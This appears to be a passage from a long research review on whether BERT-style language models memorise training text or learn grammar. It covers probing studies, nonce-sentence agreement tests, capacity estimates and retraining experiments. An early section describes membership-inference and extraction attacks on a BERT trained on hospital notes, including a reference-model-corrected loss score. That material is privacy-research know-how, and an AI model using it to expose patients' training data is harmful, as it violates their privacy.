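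They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient does not have. Guessing gives 0.5. For diagnostic codes, BERT reached 0.61, while ranking the conditions by how common they are, without using the patient's name, reached 0.93.

Only 0.3% of the sentences in the notes mention a patient's surname, so BERT had few opportunities to learn these associations. The team therefore trained another version entirely on sentences of the form used in the test, one for each patient and condition, or roughly 820,000 in all. It scored 0.78 for conditions named in the notes, below the 0.93 from ranking by frequency. For conditions that fewer than 50 patients had, it scored only 0.57, which suggests it retained little about which patients had these rare conditions, even though it had trained on the statements it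 needed to complete.

Isolated names were easier to recover. The researchers put patients' names in front of every sentence in the notes, trained a model on the result, and generated text with it. Of the 100 names that stood out most compared with ordinary BERT, 84 belonged to patients, compared with 16 for the model trained on the unaltered notes. Both counts depend on software that sometimes mistakes ordinary words for names, and the researchers considered the generation experiments inconclusive.

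Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, examined the same models with an easier test, membership inference. The goal is to determine whether a given text was in the training data, without needing the model to reproduce it. The usual method is to measure how well the model predicts the text's hidden words. This often fails because a simple sentence is easy to predict even if it is new, and a difficult one may remain hard to predict after training.

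They corrected for difficulty with a reference model, a BERT trained on medical research abstracts but not on the hospital notes. For each text s, they hid a random 15% of the tokens several times and calculated

L(s) = E(s; clinical model) − E(s; reference model)

where E is the average of minus the log-probability that a model gives the hidden tokens. A low L means that the clinical model finds the text much easier than the reference model does, which suggests that it trained on it. AUC here is the probability that a training text looks more like one than an unseen text does. The correction raised it from 0.66 to 0.90. When the researchers accepted a false alarm on 10% of unseen texts, they detected 79% of the training texts, compared with 16% without the reference model.

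The model trained with a name in front of every sentence shows why the correction matters. The random names made its training sentences harder to predict, so the uncorrected test's score fell to 0.56, little better than guessing, while the corrected test's score rose to 0.96. The model's weights clearly contained information about individual training sentences, although Lehman's team had failed to extract reliable links between names and illnesses from them.

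A trace of this kind can be far too weak for the model to reproduce a sentence from it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) could not extract any training passages from small text generators they had trained, even though membership tests on those models scored as high as 0.97 out of 1. Membership inference therefore shows that training on a text affected the model, but not that the model stored the text.

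It is also hard to decide which texts count as unseen. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that natural language is so repetitive that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it. Cooper and colleagues therefore treat a near-copy of a training text as if the model had trained on it. Hospital notes are full of stock phrases, but any near-copies among the unseen notes would make the two groups harder to tell apart, so they cannot explain the high score of 0.90.

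Mireshghallah's team trained a simple classifier to predict which training samples the test would detect. The most useful feature was the number of symbols such as asterisks and hyphens, followed by the rarity of the least common tokens. Length alone did not help. The strongest traces thus came from text that is hard to predict from grammar.

### Masked models and text generators

Carlini and colleagues found that a T5 model with 3 billion weights perfectly restored 3.5% of passages that occurred about 100 times in its training data. GPT-Neo, a text generator with 2.7 billion weights, correctly continued 53.6% of passages repeated about as often in its own training data. The models were trained on different texts and also tested differently. T5 had to fill in scattered gaps, while GPT-Neo had to produce the next 50 tokens after 150 tokens of context.

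Models can complete some of these passages without having memorised them. Carlini's team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Passages repeated 138 to 158 times were easier for T5 to restore than those repeated 159 to 196 times, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space.

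BERT-base is much smaller than these models. The closest in size is the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million weights. On a random sample of 1,000-token training passages, most of which were not heavily repeated, this model correctly produced the last 50 tokens about 4% of the time. A larger GPT-2 model that had not trained on the collection did so about 2% of the time.

One likely reason for the gap between the two types of model is that a text generator learns to predict every token of a passage on each pass, whereas a masked model learns to predict only about 15%. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) notes that the original BERT also reused masks chosen before training, so it was trained to predict some words repeatedly and others not at all. The clinical models used three fixed sets of masks. By this reference's calculation, only 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%, of the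 tokens in the notes ever served as targets, which would have made names and illnesses harder to memorise.

A fairer comparison would change only the training task. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing two text generators of about 3 billion weights. One learned only to continue text, while the other also learned to fill in a missing middle section from the text on both sides. They performed almost equally well on eight standard tasks. When given only the preceding text, the first model reproduced more training passages overall, but the second reproduced more of the passages repeated most often in training. So the effect of the training task depends on repetition, and a single ratio of memorisation between masked models and text generators is unlikely to hold for all text.

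Masked diffusion models, a recent type of text generator, are trained more like BERT. They start from a passage with many hidden tokens and fill them in over several steps. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition of extraction to these models, with the usual test of continuing a passage as a special case. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) varies which tokens the model is given: the beginning, the end, both edges, the middle, or a random selection. It also includes a targeted test that hides only a sensitive detail.

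The targeted test would suit BERT well. Lehman's team mostly used short artificial sentences, not the original notes, and the amount of context can greatly affect how much a model reproduces. Carlini's team found that a text generator with 6 billion weights reproduced 33% of their selected passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. BERT might restore a patient's illness from the full note even if it cannot do so from the name alone. The test would also need to be run on a model that had never seen the note, because a model may be able to infer the illness from the symptoms and drugs mentioned there.

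Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of ModernBERT or the other recent encoders as of December 2026. An older study, *Retentive or Forgetful?* (2023), compared pretrained BERT and GPT-2 models with untrained ones as they learned new facts. The pretrained models forgot facts at first but retained them much better after repetition, and longer pre-training made them memorise faster. General knowledge of language may therefore help a model store particular facts, which is another reason not to treat the two as competing.

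### How much text the weights could hold

Extraction tests can miss memorised text, so it helps to know how much a network could store at most. Morris's team approach this through compression. A text to which a model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to write down with the best code based on that model. If the trained model allows a shorter code than general knowledge of language does, it must hold information about that particular text. In practice, they compare it with a reference model that stands for general knowledge:

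mem(x) = log₂ p(x | trained model) − log₂ p(x | reference model)

Negative values count as zero. Suppose the training text contains a seven-digit phone number. If the reference model gives each digit a probability of one in ten, it needs about 23 bits to encode the number. If the trained model gives every correct digit a probability of one, it needs no bits, so it has memorised about 23 bits. If both models give "bark" a probability of 0.9 after "The dogs near the gate", the measured memorisation is zero, however the trained model arrived at that probability.

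Morris and colleagues call this quantity unintended memorisation, and use "generalisation" for information that the reference model also contains. The distinction depends on the reference model, so a proverb that both models have stored does not count as memorised, as with counterfactual memorisation.

To find the maximum, they trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The amount memorised grew with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised this only slightly, to 3.8. But the estimate depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. That figure is the most its models stored in the datasets tried, so they may have been able to hold more.

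At 3.6 bits per weight, BERT-base's 110 million weights could store 396 million bits, or about 50 megabytes. Its training text had 3.3 billion words. A reasonable estimate for storing each word is 5 to 10 bits, depending on how well general knowledge of English predicts it. The table shows what share of the text BERT could store word for word if it used its entire capacity to do so.

| Bits per weight | Total capacity | Share of text at 5 bits per word | Share of text at 10 bits per word |
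|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 50 megabytes | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.8 | 11 megabytes | 0.5% | 0.3% |

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured a masked model's capacity in this way. BERT learns to fill gaps, which takes fewer bits than storing a whole passage, but it also needs some of its capacity for everything else it does. Still, the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of about forty for BERT to hold most of its training text verbatim.

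In Morris's experiments with real text, models memorised the whole dataset when they had the capacity. When the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model retained less about each training passage and began to predict new text better. With enough data, it completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so its ability to complete them came entirely from generalisation. The researchers suggest that a model without room for individual examples has to save space by storing what the examples have in common.

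One of the models Morris's team trained had 124 million weights, about as many as BERT-base. When it trained on 1.5 million sequences of 64 tokens, a simple membership test scored 98%. With 13.6 million sequences, the score fell to 53%, where 50% is guessing. BERT's training text was nearly four times as large as this bigger set. These results are consistent with the successful tests on hospital notes, which used a reference model to correct for difficulty. Morris's team used no such correction, and the uncorrected test was weak on the hospital notes too.

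A toy experiment gives some support to the idea that limited space favours learning rules over memorising. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained text generators on sums and differences of single digits, leaving out every combination of 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 weights, solved the missing problems, while models with 5,000 to 10 million weights solved the training problems but failed on the missing ones. The evidence is weak because only four problems were left out, and the small model failed on nearly all problems with numbers from 10 to 19. The larger models also had far more weights than problems to learn, whereas BERT was trained on thirty words of text for every weight.

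A model with a low average can still memorise a great deal of text. At 5 to 10 bits per word, 50 megabytes would hold 40 to 80 million words, or several hundred novels. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that large text generators store parts of their training text, but not all of it. In one of Morris's models, trained mainly on English text, seventeen of the twenty most memorised sequences contained other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese sequence in full from a single token. This agrees with the results on hospital notes, where symbols and rare tokens made a text easier to detect. Verbatim memory seems concentrated in unusual material, which researchers don't normally use to test grammar.

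The capacity limit is much weaker evidence against memorising fragments and knowledge of particular words. Specifying two tokens from BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 takes about 30 bits, so 50 megabytes could store 13 million token pairs. Such a table could cover a large part of ordinary English, and the mosaic memory that Gan and colleagues describe could cover more.

Grammar, by contrast, may need very little space. Marking each of the 30,000 tokens as singular, plural or neither would take at most 48,000 bits, about 1/8,000 of BERT's estimated capacity. A full grammar of English would need much more, but even a BERT with excellent grammar might use most of its capacity for facts, word meanings and common phrases.

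## Testing grammar on words and sentences the model has not seen

Memorised word pairs and common phrases would not help BERT with new combinations of words, so researchers have tested it on nonsensical sentences and invented words. The view that BERT handles syntax in its middle layers comes from a larger body of research that uses ordinary text. Ruzzetti and colleagues cited this view when they found their weight correlations in those layers.

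### Reading syntax from the layers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from a larger model's activations. To probe one layer of BERT for parts of speech, researchers run sentences through BERT without changing its weights and collect the 768 numbers the layer computes for each word. They then train the probe to predict from these numbers whether the word is a noun, a verb and so on, and test it on other sentences. If it does well, the layer's activations contain information about parts of speech.

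In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) probed BERT for eight properties. Each probe received activations only for the words it was labelling, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. These activations were a weighted average of all the layers, and each probe learned its own weights. On average, the probes for parts of speech drew on the lowest layers, followed by those for phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

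Tenney's team also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each layer improved the score. In BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the biggest improvements for many properties came in layers 1 to 7, whereas the learned shares were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The team thinks the probes could guess many easy cases from shallow statistics. For parts of speech, 89% of the answers were already right using only the input to the first layer.

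The same properties appeared at about the same relative depth in BERT-base, so layers 9 to 20 of the large model correspond roughly to layers 5 to 10 of BERT-base's twelve. The strongest weight correlations, in the fifth to seventh layers, lie within this range, but the range covers half the network. The layers with the biggest improvements correspond to the first three or four layers of BERT-base, where Ruzzetti's team found no strong correlation with syntax. The two kinds of study therefore agree only loosely. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), who reviewed 337 articles in *The Grammar of Transformers*, report that earlier reviews also placed much of the syntactic information in the middle layers. But de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found that in a Dutch BERT and multilingual BERT, information about parts of speech was spread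 over several layers with different specialisations.

The learned shares can also mislead. Suppose two layers contain the same information, but the numbers in one are a tenth of the size. A probe must give that layer ten times the share to use both equally, which makes it look more important. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found such differences between the layers of XLNet, a relative of BERT that learns to predict words in a shuffled order. The numbers differ much less in size between BERT's layers, so the problem is smaller there.

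Fayyaz's team instead measured how many bits it takes to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender trains a probe on a growing part of the data and uses it to encode the labels of the next part. If there are N labels of K possible kinds, the score is

compression = N log₂ K / (bits needed with the probe)

For example, encoding 1,000 labels of 32 kinds takes 5,000 bits without a probe. If the probe reduces this to 500 bits, the compression is 10. A probe that needs thousands of examples to predict well scores lower than one that needs only a few, even if both end up equally accurate.

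By this measure, BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA all improved towards the middle layers and declined near the end. The information was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another network has replaced. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training task causes the difference. BERT and XLNet have to produce a particular word at the end, which may displace grammatical information from the last layers, whereas ELECTRA still needs the context there. Syntax therefore has no fixed place in transformers generally, which is consistent with the weight study because its models are all BERTs.

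Even for BERT, a probe cannot identify which weights produce the syntactic information it detects. Each layer adds its output to what it receives, so information that layer 2 computes may still be readable in layer 5. A probe of layer 5 can therefore succeed even if the weight matrices in that layer contribute nothing to syntax.

### Whether the probe has learned the answer itself

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may memorise which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 used for parts of speech, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always be number 12 and "run" always number 31. Since no rule connects these labels, a probe can do well only by learning them word by word. Its selectivity is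 the difference between two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an older network that is not a transformer. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on labels assigned to words at random. A probe with an extra layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was hardly better at parts of speech but far better at memorising. Reducing the extra layer to ten units cut its accuracy on the random labels to 80.6% and left its accuracy on parts of speech almost unchanged.

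Selectivity also changed which of ELMo's layers looked best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer. A small difference in accuracy between two layers may therefore reflect how easily a probe can memorise from them.

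Control tasks have their own weakness, because a high score on random labels may not be due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this argument about a probe that scored 74%. If the activations reveal which word is present, they contain what is needed to look up any label that depends only on the word. The description-length measure that Fayyaz's team used comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which presents it as an alternative that needs less tuning of the probe. Control tasks remain in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends them as a baseline.

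Another check is to probe an untrained BERT. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared the pretrained model with one with random weights, and with the pretrained token embeddings alone, which ignore context. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100.

| Property | Pretrained BERT | Token table only | Random BERT |
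|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | 88.5 | 83.9 |
| Phrases | 84.4 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical relations | 95.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | 79.3 | 77.8 |

Most of each score can be reached without any pre-training. On phrases, the random network beats the token table, presumably because its attention layers still mix in information from neighbouring words. Pre-training adds 13 to 18 points to the random network's scores. But the sentences were ordinary, so the gain could come from knowing which words tend to go together as well as from grammar.

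### Probing sentences of invented words

A probe may connect "dog" with "barked" because dogs bark, without using any information about sentence structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing many of the words in English sentences with invented ones. They kept grammatical words such as "the" and gave the invented words normal endings. The results resemble Lewis Carroll's "the slithy toves", whose structure is clear to English readers even if they don't know what "slithy" and "toves" mean.

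Two probes were trained on normal sentences and tested on invented ones, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. One probe predicted which pairs of words are directly linked in a sentence's grammatical tree. The percentage of links it found was lower on the invented sentences, by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. With BERT, it was still 20.4 points higher than for a baseline that used only each word's position and a fixed list of numbers for the word.

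The other probe estimated how many links separate any two words in the tree, and the researchers scored it by rank correlation with the true distances. BERT's lead over a baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. This baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. GPT-2 scored just below a simpler baseline that linked each word to its neighbour, at 0.580 against 0.584. Such baselines do well partly because the task allows few answers. A five-word sentence, for example, has only 125 possible trees if the links have no labels or direction.

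Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because a probe trained on normal sentences can learn to rely on meaning even when the activations also contain grammatical information. Such a probe fails once the meaning is gone. Training the probe on invented words would help, but they had too few. BERT also receives an unfamiliar word as several fragments, which may cause further errors.

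BERT's remaining 20.4-point lead is more informative than the drop. BERT cannot have stored associations between made-up words, so the lead must come from something else. That need not be a full grammar, since the sentences still contain word endings and words like "the" and "of", and BERT could have learned common patterns among them.

### Choosing the verb in nonsensical sentences

Researchers can test subject-verb agreement without a probe by hiding the verb and checking whether BERT predicts the correct form. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) used Wikipedia sentences with attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. In a sentence about "several herbs, including peppermint and caraway", for example, BERT had to prefer "have" to "has". BERT-base chose correctly 97% of the time, and its accuracy was almost the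 same with four attractors as with one.

However, BERT had trained on Wikipedia. Goldberg therefore also tested it on 383 nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. An earlier team had made these by replacing the content words of real sentences with random words of the same type and form. Accuracy fell by 14 points to 83% for BERT-base, and the larger BERT reached 80%. An older kind of network had scored 74%, although it had seen only the words before the verb. Wei and colleagues trained their own BERT and tested it on a much larger set of nonce sentences. Its error rate was 16.8%, almost the same as Goldberg had found.

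Goldberg concluded that the results rule out simple memorisation of Wikipedia and suggest syntactic generalisation. The case against memorisation is convincing, since a model that had only stored whole sentences would have to guess, and guessing would give 50%. The case for syntactic generalisation is less certain because replacing the content words leaves other clues to number, such as "two" or "their". Only 72 of the 383 sentences had any attractors, which is too few for a precise comparison.

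Lasri, Lenci and Poibeau (2022), in *Does BERT really agree?*, made the test stricter. They used nine sentence patterns, with 10,000 nonce sentences for each, and chose words such as "the" and "my" that go with both singular and plural nouns. Any noun between the subject and verb (an attractor) always had the opposite number to the subject. When there was no attractor, as in "The pepper falls and pulls", BERT did nearly as well on nonce sentences as on meaningful ones. But its accuracy fell close to 50% on the four patterns with an attractor, such as "The gift in the origins reflects", roughly 35 points below the 84% to 89% Goldberg had found on meaningful sentences with the same patterns.

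A score near 50% may reflect a mix of two rules rather than guessing. The grammatical rule gives the right verb in every one of these sentences, and agreement with the nearest noun always gives the wrong one. In the other patterns the nearest noun is the subject, so BERT's success there does not show which rule it followed. Agreement with the nearest noun is a general rule that works on unseen words, but it is not the rule of English. BERT does not follow it consistently, or it would have failed on Goldberg's Wikipedia sentences.

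The same team then replaced one word at a time in real Wikipedia sentences. Replacing the subject with another noun of the same number made little difference. In several patterns with an attractor, replacing words next to the verb did the most harm, including words in a separate clause that should not affect agreement. BERT's choice depends on familiar words near the verb, much as one would expect if it used stored fragments.

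Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on meaningful sentences they did not expect it to have seen, and they take this as further evidence of memorisation. But the second set consists of sentences like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", built from templates with a small vocabulary. They also differ from Wikipedia in style, which could explain some of the gap. A better comparison would use Wikipedia articles written after BERT was trained.

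### What people do with the same sentences

A drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences does not by itself show that a speaker or model lacks grammar, because meaning is a legitimate clue. In "the author near the mechanics writes", a reader can use the fact that authors write to find the subject. Nonce sentences remove this help, and they can also be hard to parse. For example, BERT did badly on sentences like "The prisons insist the surprise happens", where "the surprise" could at first be read as the object of "insist". It did well again when the researchers added "that" after the first verb.

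In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) tested people on the same nine patterns, using 30 meaningful and 30 nonce sentences for each. The 270 participants saw both versions of a sentence, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings", and picked the better one. They too made more mistakes on nonce sentences in almost every pattern, especially in those with attractors. Across the nine patterns, human accuracy correlated fairly closely with BERT's (R² = 0.65 for nonce sentences and 0.61 for meaningful ones).

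BERT's accuracy generally fell further than people's when there was an attractor. People also struggled with some complex sentences without one, which suggests that people and BERT don't process agreement in exactly the same way. The comparison is inexact because people chose between complete sentences while BERT filled a gap. English speakers presumably know the agreement rule, yet their accuracy fell too, so some of BERT's drop is compatible with knowing the rule. BERT's additional drop is better evidence that it depends on particular words.

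Agreement is also among the easier parts of grammar for transformers. Graichen and colleagues collected results from 25 articles that used BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs (two sentences that differ in one point, one of them ungrammatical). The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning, such as where "any" or "ever" can appear. Most models did much better than chance, and those trained on more text generally scored higher. Across studies of 113 languages, accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a five-level scale of how much digital material a language has. Both accounts predict that accuracy improves with more data, because a model needs data whether it learns rules or stores fragments.

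### Forming nouns from invented adjectives

Agreement is so regular that a rule and an analogy with stored examples usually predict the same form. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* therefore examines a less regular part of English, nouns formed from adjectives with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity", as in "availability", and those in "-ish" take "-ness", as in "selfishness". Adjectives in "-ive" and "-ous" vary between the two. The study used GPT-J, a text generator whose training data is public, so the researchers could check which words were in that data.

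They fitted two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in that data. One derives rules, such as "add -ity after -tive", and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores every example and chooses the ending whose examples have the highest total similarity to the new word. The researchers then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings and confirmed that neither the adjectives nor the possible nouns occurred in the training data. For each adjective, they compared GPT-J's preferred noun, averaging over twelve prompts, with the two models' choices. The table gives the percentage of matches for the better version of each model.

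| Adjective ending | Rule model | Analogy model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 70.3 |

For the invented adjective "pepulative", the rule model predicted "-ity" because that is the usual ending after "-tive". GPT-J predicted "-ness", as did the analogy model when it counted every occurrence of a word. One of the closest real words is "manipulative", and the training data contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" 26 times.

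The researchers also found that GPT-J was more confident about common real nouns than rare ones for all ten adjective endings they studied, even for endings that almost always take "-ness". If it built regular nouns by rule each time, the frequency of the finished noun should not matter. They conclude that GPT-J stores many of these nouns and handles none of the endings by rule.

GPT-J had never seen the invented adjectives, so verbatim recall cannot explain those results. Its sensitivity to individual neighbours and to frequency is also hard to explain by rules alone. But the case for analogy is weaker than the conclusion suggests. With 50 adjectives per ending, the analogy model's advantage is one or two words, and the model still disagrees with GPT-J on about three in ten variable cases. The frequency effect rules out a system that only applies rules, but a system that has a rule and also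 remembers common results could produce it.

The choices of 22 English speakers fitted the analogy model best when it counted each word once, however often the word occurred, whereas GPT-J's choices fitted the version that counted every occurrence. GPT-J's generalisations therefore seem to stay closer to the training text than people's do. It is unknown whether BERT resembles GPT-J in this respect.

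### Linguistic organisation in token vectors

In September 2026, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn reported a way to find linguistic organisation in the layers without a probe, in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*. Each layer computes a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers with a direction and a length. For each token in a passage, they measured how closely the other vectors point in the same direction as that token's vector, and tested whether this predicts their lengths. If it does, they call the token a magnet. Vectors that point the same way as the magnet are longer than the rest if it is attracting and shorter if it is repelling. The magnet's strength is the R² of this relationship between direction and length.

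They analysed 100 English paragraphs with BERT and four text generators. In the early layers of all five models, the repelling magnets were mostly function words such as "the" and "and", rather than nouns and verbs. The correlation between a token's magnet score and its type reached about 0.8, then declined in deeper layers. This separates two broad classes of words, but it is not direct evidence of grammar, because function words are also the most common words, and a network could treat common words differently without encoding anything about sentence structure.

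To test whether the magnets matter, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of BERT to label parts of speech and another to classify texts as positive or negative. They then zeroed the vectors of strong magnets in one layer at a time, choosing repelling magnets in early layers and attracting ones in late layers. As a control, they zeroed the vectors of an equal number of random tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy afterwards, with layers numbered from 1.

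| Layer | Parts of speech, random tokens | Parts of speech, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

Removing early magnets damaged part-of-speech labelling far more, and removing late ones damaged sentiment judgement more. This supports the idea that BERT processes grammar before meaning. Unlike an ordinary probe, the experiment also shows that the model uses these vectors.

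The random control does not rule out that accuracy fell because the early magnets are mostly function words, which help to identify the words around them whether or not their vectors act as magnets. Removing function words that are weak magnets would show which property matters. The 6.8% accuracy is also probably lower than giving every word the most common label would achieve, so the intervention may have disrupted the network in general. Tenney's team found a score of 89% before the first layer, which suggests that labelling parts of speech requires little syntax.

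The experiment does not directly support the weight correlations either, because the effects on parts of speech came from the first three layers, while those correlations peaked in the fifth to seventh. BERT has few strong magnets in its middle layers, so the team did not test those layers.

### Which weights are responsible

Correct answers on new sentences rule out a look-up of whole sentences, but they do not show which weights produce the answers. BERT may choose "sing" after "The admissions" because the token table marks "admissions" as plural and an attention matrix passes this on to the verb. It could also combine traces of many training sentences with plural nouns, spread over several layers. Both mechanisms would work on new sentences and could give the same score.

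Probes do not settle this, because the information they find in the activations may not affect the model's predictions. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that BERT's predictions are insensitive to some malformed input, and says it is likely that BERT often does not need its syntactic knowledge for its tasks. To establish what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside it and observe the effect. Graichen and colleagues report that only 19% of the studies they reviewed did this.

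## Retraining models on altered text

Researchers can also train two models in the same way, except for one change to the second model's training text, and compare the results. If the second model's text contains no examples of a construction and the model still handles it correctly, it cannot have memorised one. Researchers cannot be sure that a construction was absent from the released BERT's training text, partly because the collection of books it trained on is no longer publicly available. Every change to the text requires a new training run, so many of these experiments use small models or much less text than BERT had.

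### Nouns and verbs that never occurred together

Wei and colleagues trained a BERT model on English Wikipedia, about 2.3 billion tokens, so they could count how often each noun and verb had appeared together. They wanted to know whether BERT behaves as if it follows a rule perfectly, has only item-specific knowledge, or has the rule but sometimes misclassifies words as singular or plural.

They tested BERT on 23,298 real Wikipedia sentences and on 7.5 million nonce sentences, which they made by putting 200 nouns and 336 verbs into 56 sentence frames. A pair counted as seen if the subject and the correct verb form had occurred in the same training sentence at least once. They also calculated how often two simple strategies would be wrong. One always picks the verb form that is more common overall, and the other picks the form that occurred more often with that subject. The table gives the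 percentage of errors.

| | Real sentences, seen pairs | Real sentences, unseen pairs | Nonce sentences, seen pairs | Nonce sentences, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Look-up of pairs | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

On unseen pairs, the look-up performs at chance, with an error rate of 50%. BERT's error rate on these pairs is 8.8% in real sentences, which a table of noun-verb pairs cannot explain. BERT makes more errors on unseen pairs than on seen ones, but this may be because it trained on some of the test sentences, whose pairs would all count as seen. Its training data included Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test sentences. On nonce sentences, which BERT cannot have trained on, the difference in error rate is only two percentage points.

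These results are also better than those of Lasri's team, who found that the released BERT was right only about half the time on nonce sentences when a noun of the opposite number came before the verb. In Wei's frames with one distracting phrase between subject and verb, BERT erred 15.2% of the time. Each frame appeared equally often with singular and plural subjects, so the distracting noun had the opposite number in about half the sentences. Even if all the errors fell in that half, the error rate there would be about 30%. The two teams used different sentence patterns, which may account for much of the gap.

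### Changing how often BERT sees a verb

BERT's errors depended heavily on how common the correct verb form was relative to the wrong one. On nonce sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. For example, "combat" is also a noun and occurs 102 times as often as "combats". BERT was wrong in 0.2% of the sentences that required "combat" and in 79.6% of those that required "combats".

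Common and rare words differ in many ways besides frequency, so Wei's team manipulated frequency directly. They chose 60 verbs, removed every sentence containing them from the training text, and then put back a fixed number of sentences with the singular form and the same number with the plural. They trained a new BERT for each of nine frequencies, from 1 to 10,000. The table shows the percentage of errors on nonce sentences for five of these frequencies.

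| Training sentences per verb form | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 50.1 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 45.1 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 20.4 | 20.0 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 14.5 |

From ten sentences upwards, the two columns are almost the same. BERT gets better at a verb with more training examples of it, and it hardly matters whether those examples include the particular subject. This is consistent with BERT learning that "emphasizes" is singular and then being able to combine it with any singular noun. The result for seen pairs in the first row comes from only 672 test sentences. BERT needs somewhere between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn whether it is singular or plural, although Wei and colleagues point out that one sentence such as "All of the dogs dax" is enough in principle to show that "dax" is plural.

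They then used two probes to find the source of the errors. One predicted whether the subject was singular or plural from BERT's activations at the hidden verb. The other predicted whether a verb form was singular or plural from the activations for that verb. The second probe improved when the verbs appeared more often in BERT's training, while the first stayed the same. The two probes' combined errors came close to BERT's own error rate on agreement, as we would expect from a learner that has the right rule but misclassifies some words.

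Wei and colleagues also fixed the number of training sentences with one form of a verb at 100 or 1,000 and varied the number with the other form from 1 to 10,000. The more common the other form became, the more often BERT chose it wrongly. But the probe could identify whether the rarer form was singular or plural just as well as before, so misclassification of that form does not explain these errors. The researchers see this as a sign of item-specific learning. They leave open whether BERT lacks an agreement rule or has one that a preference for common words overrides.

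BERT could have learned the rule and still favour common words, because its training rewards it for estimating how probable each word is. Suppose BERT assigns a 95% probability to the subject of an odd sentence being singular, but the plural form of the verb is 100 times as common in plural contexts as the singular form is in singular ones. The plural form is still the better prediction, because 0.05 × 100 is more than 0.95 × 1. On this account, BERT combines a rule about number with information about particular verbs, so its weights must hold both.

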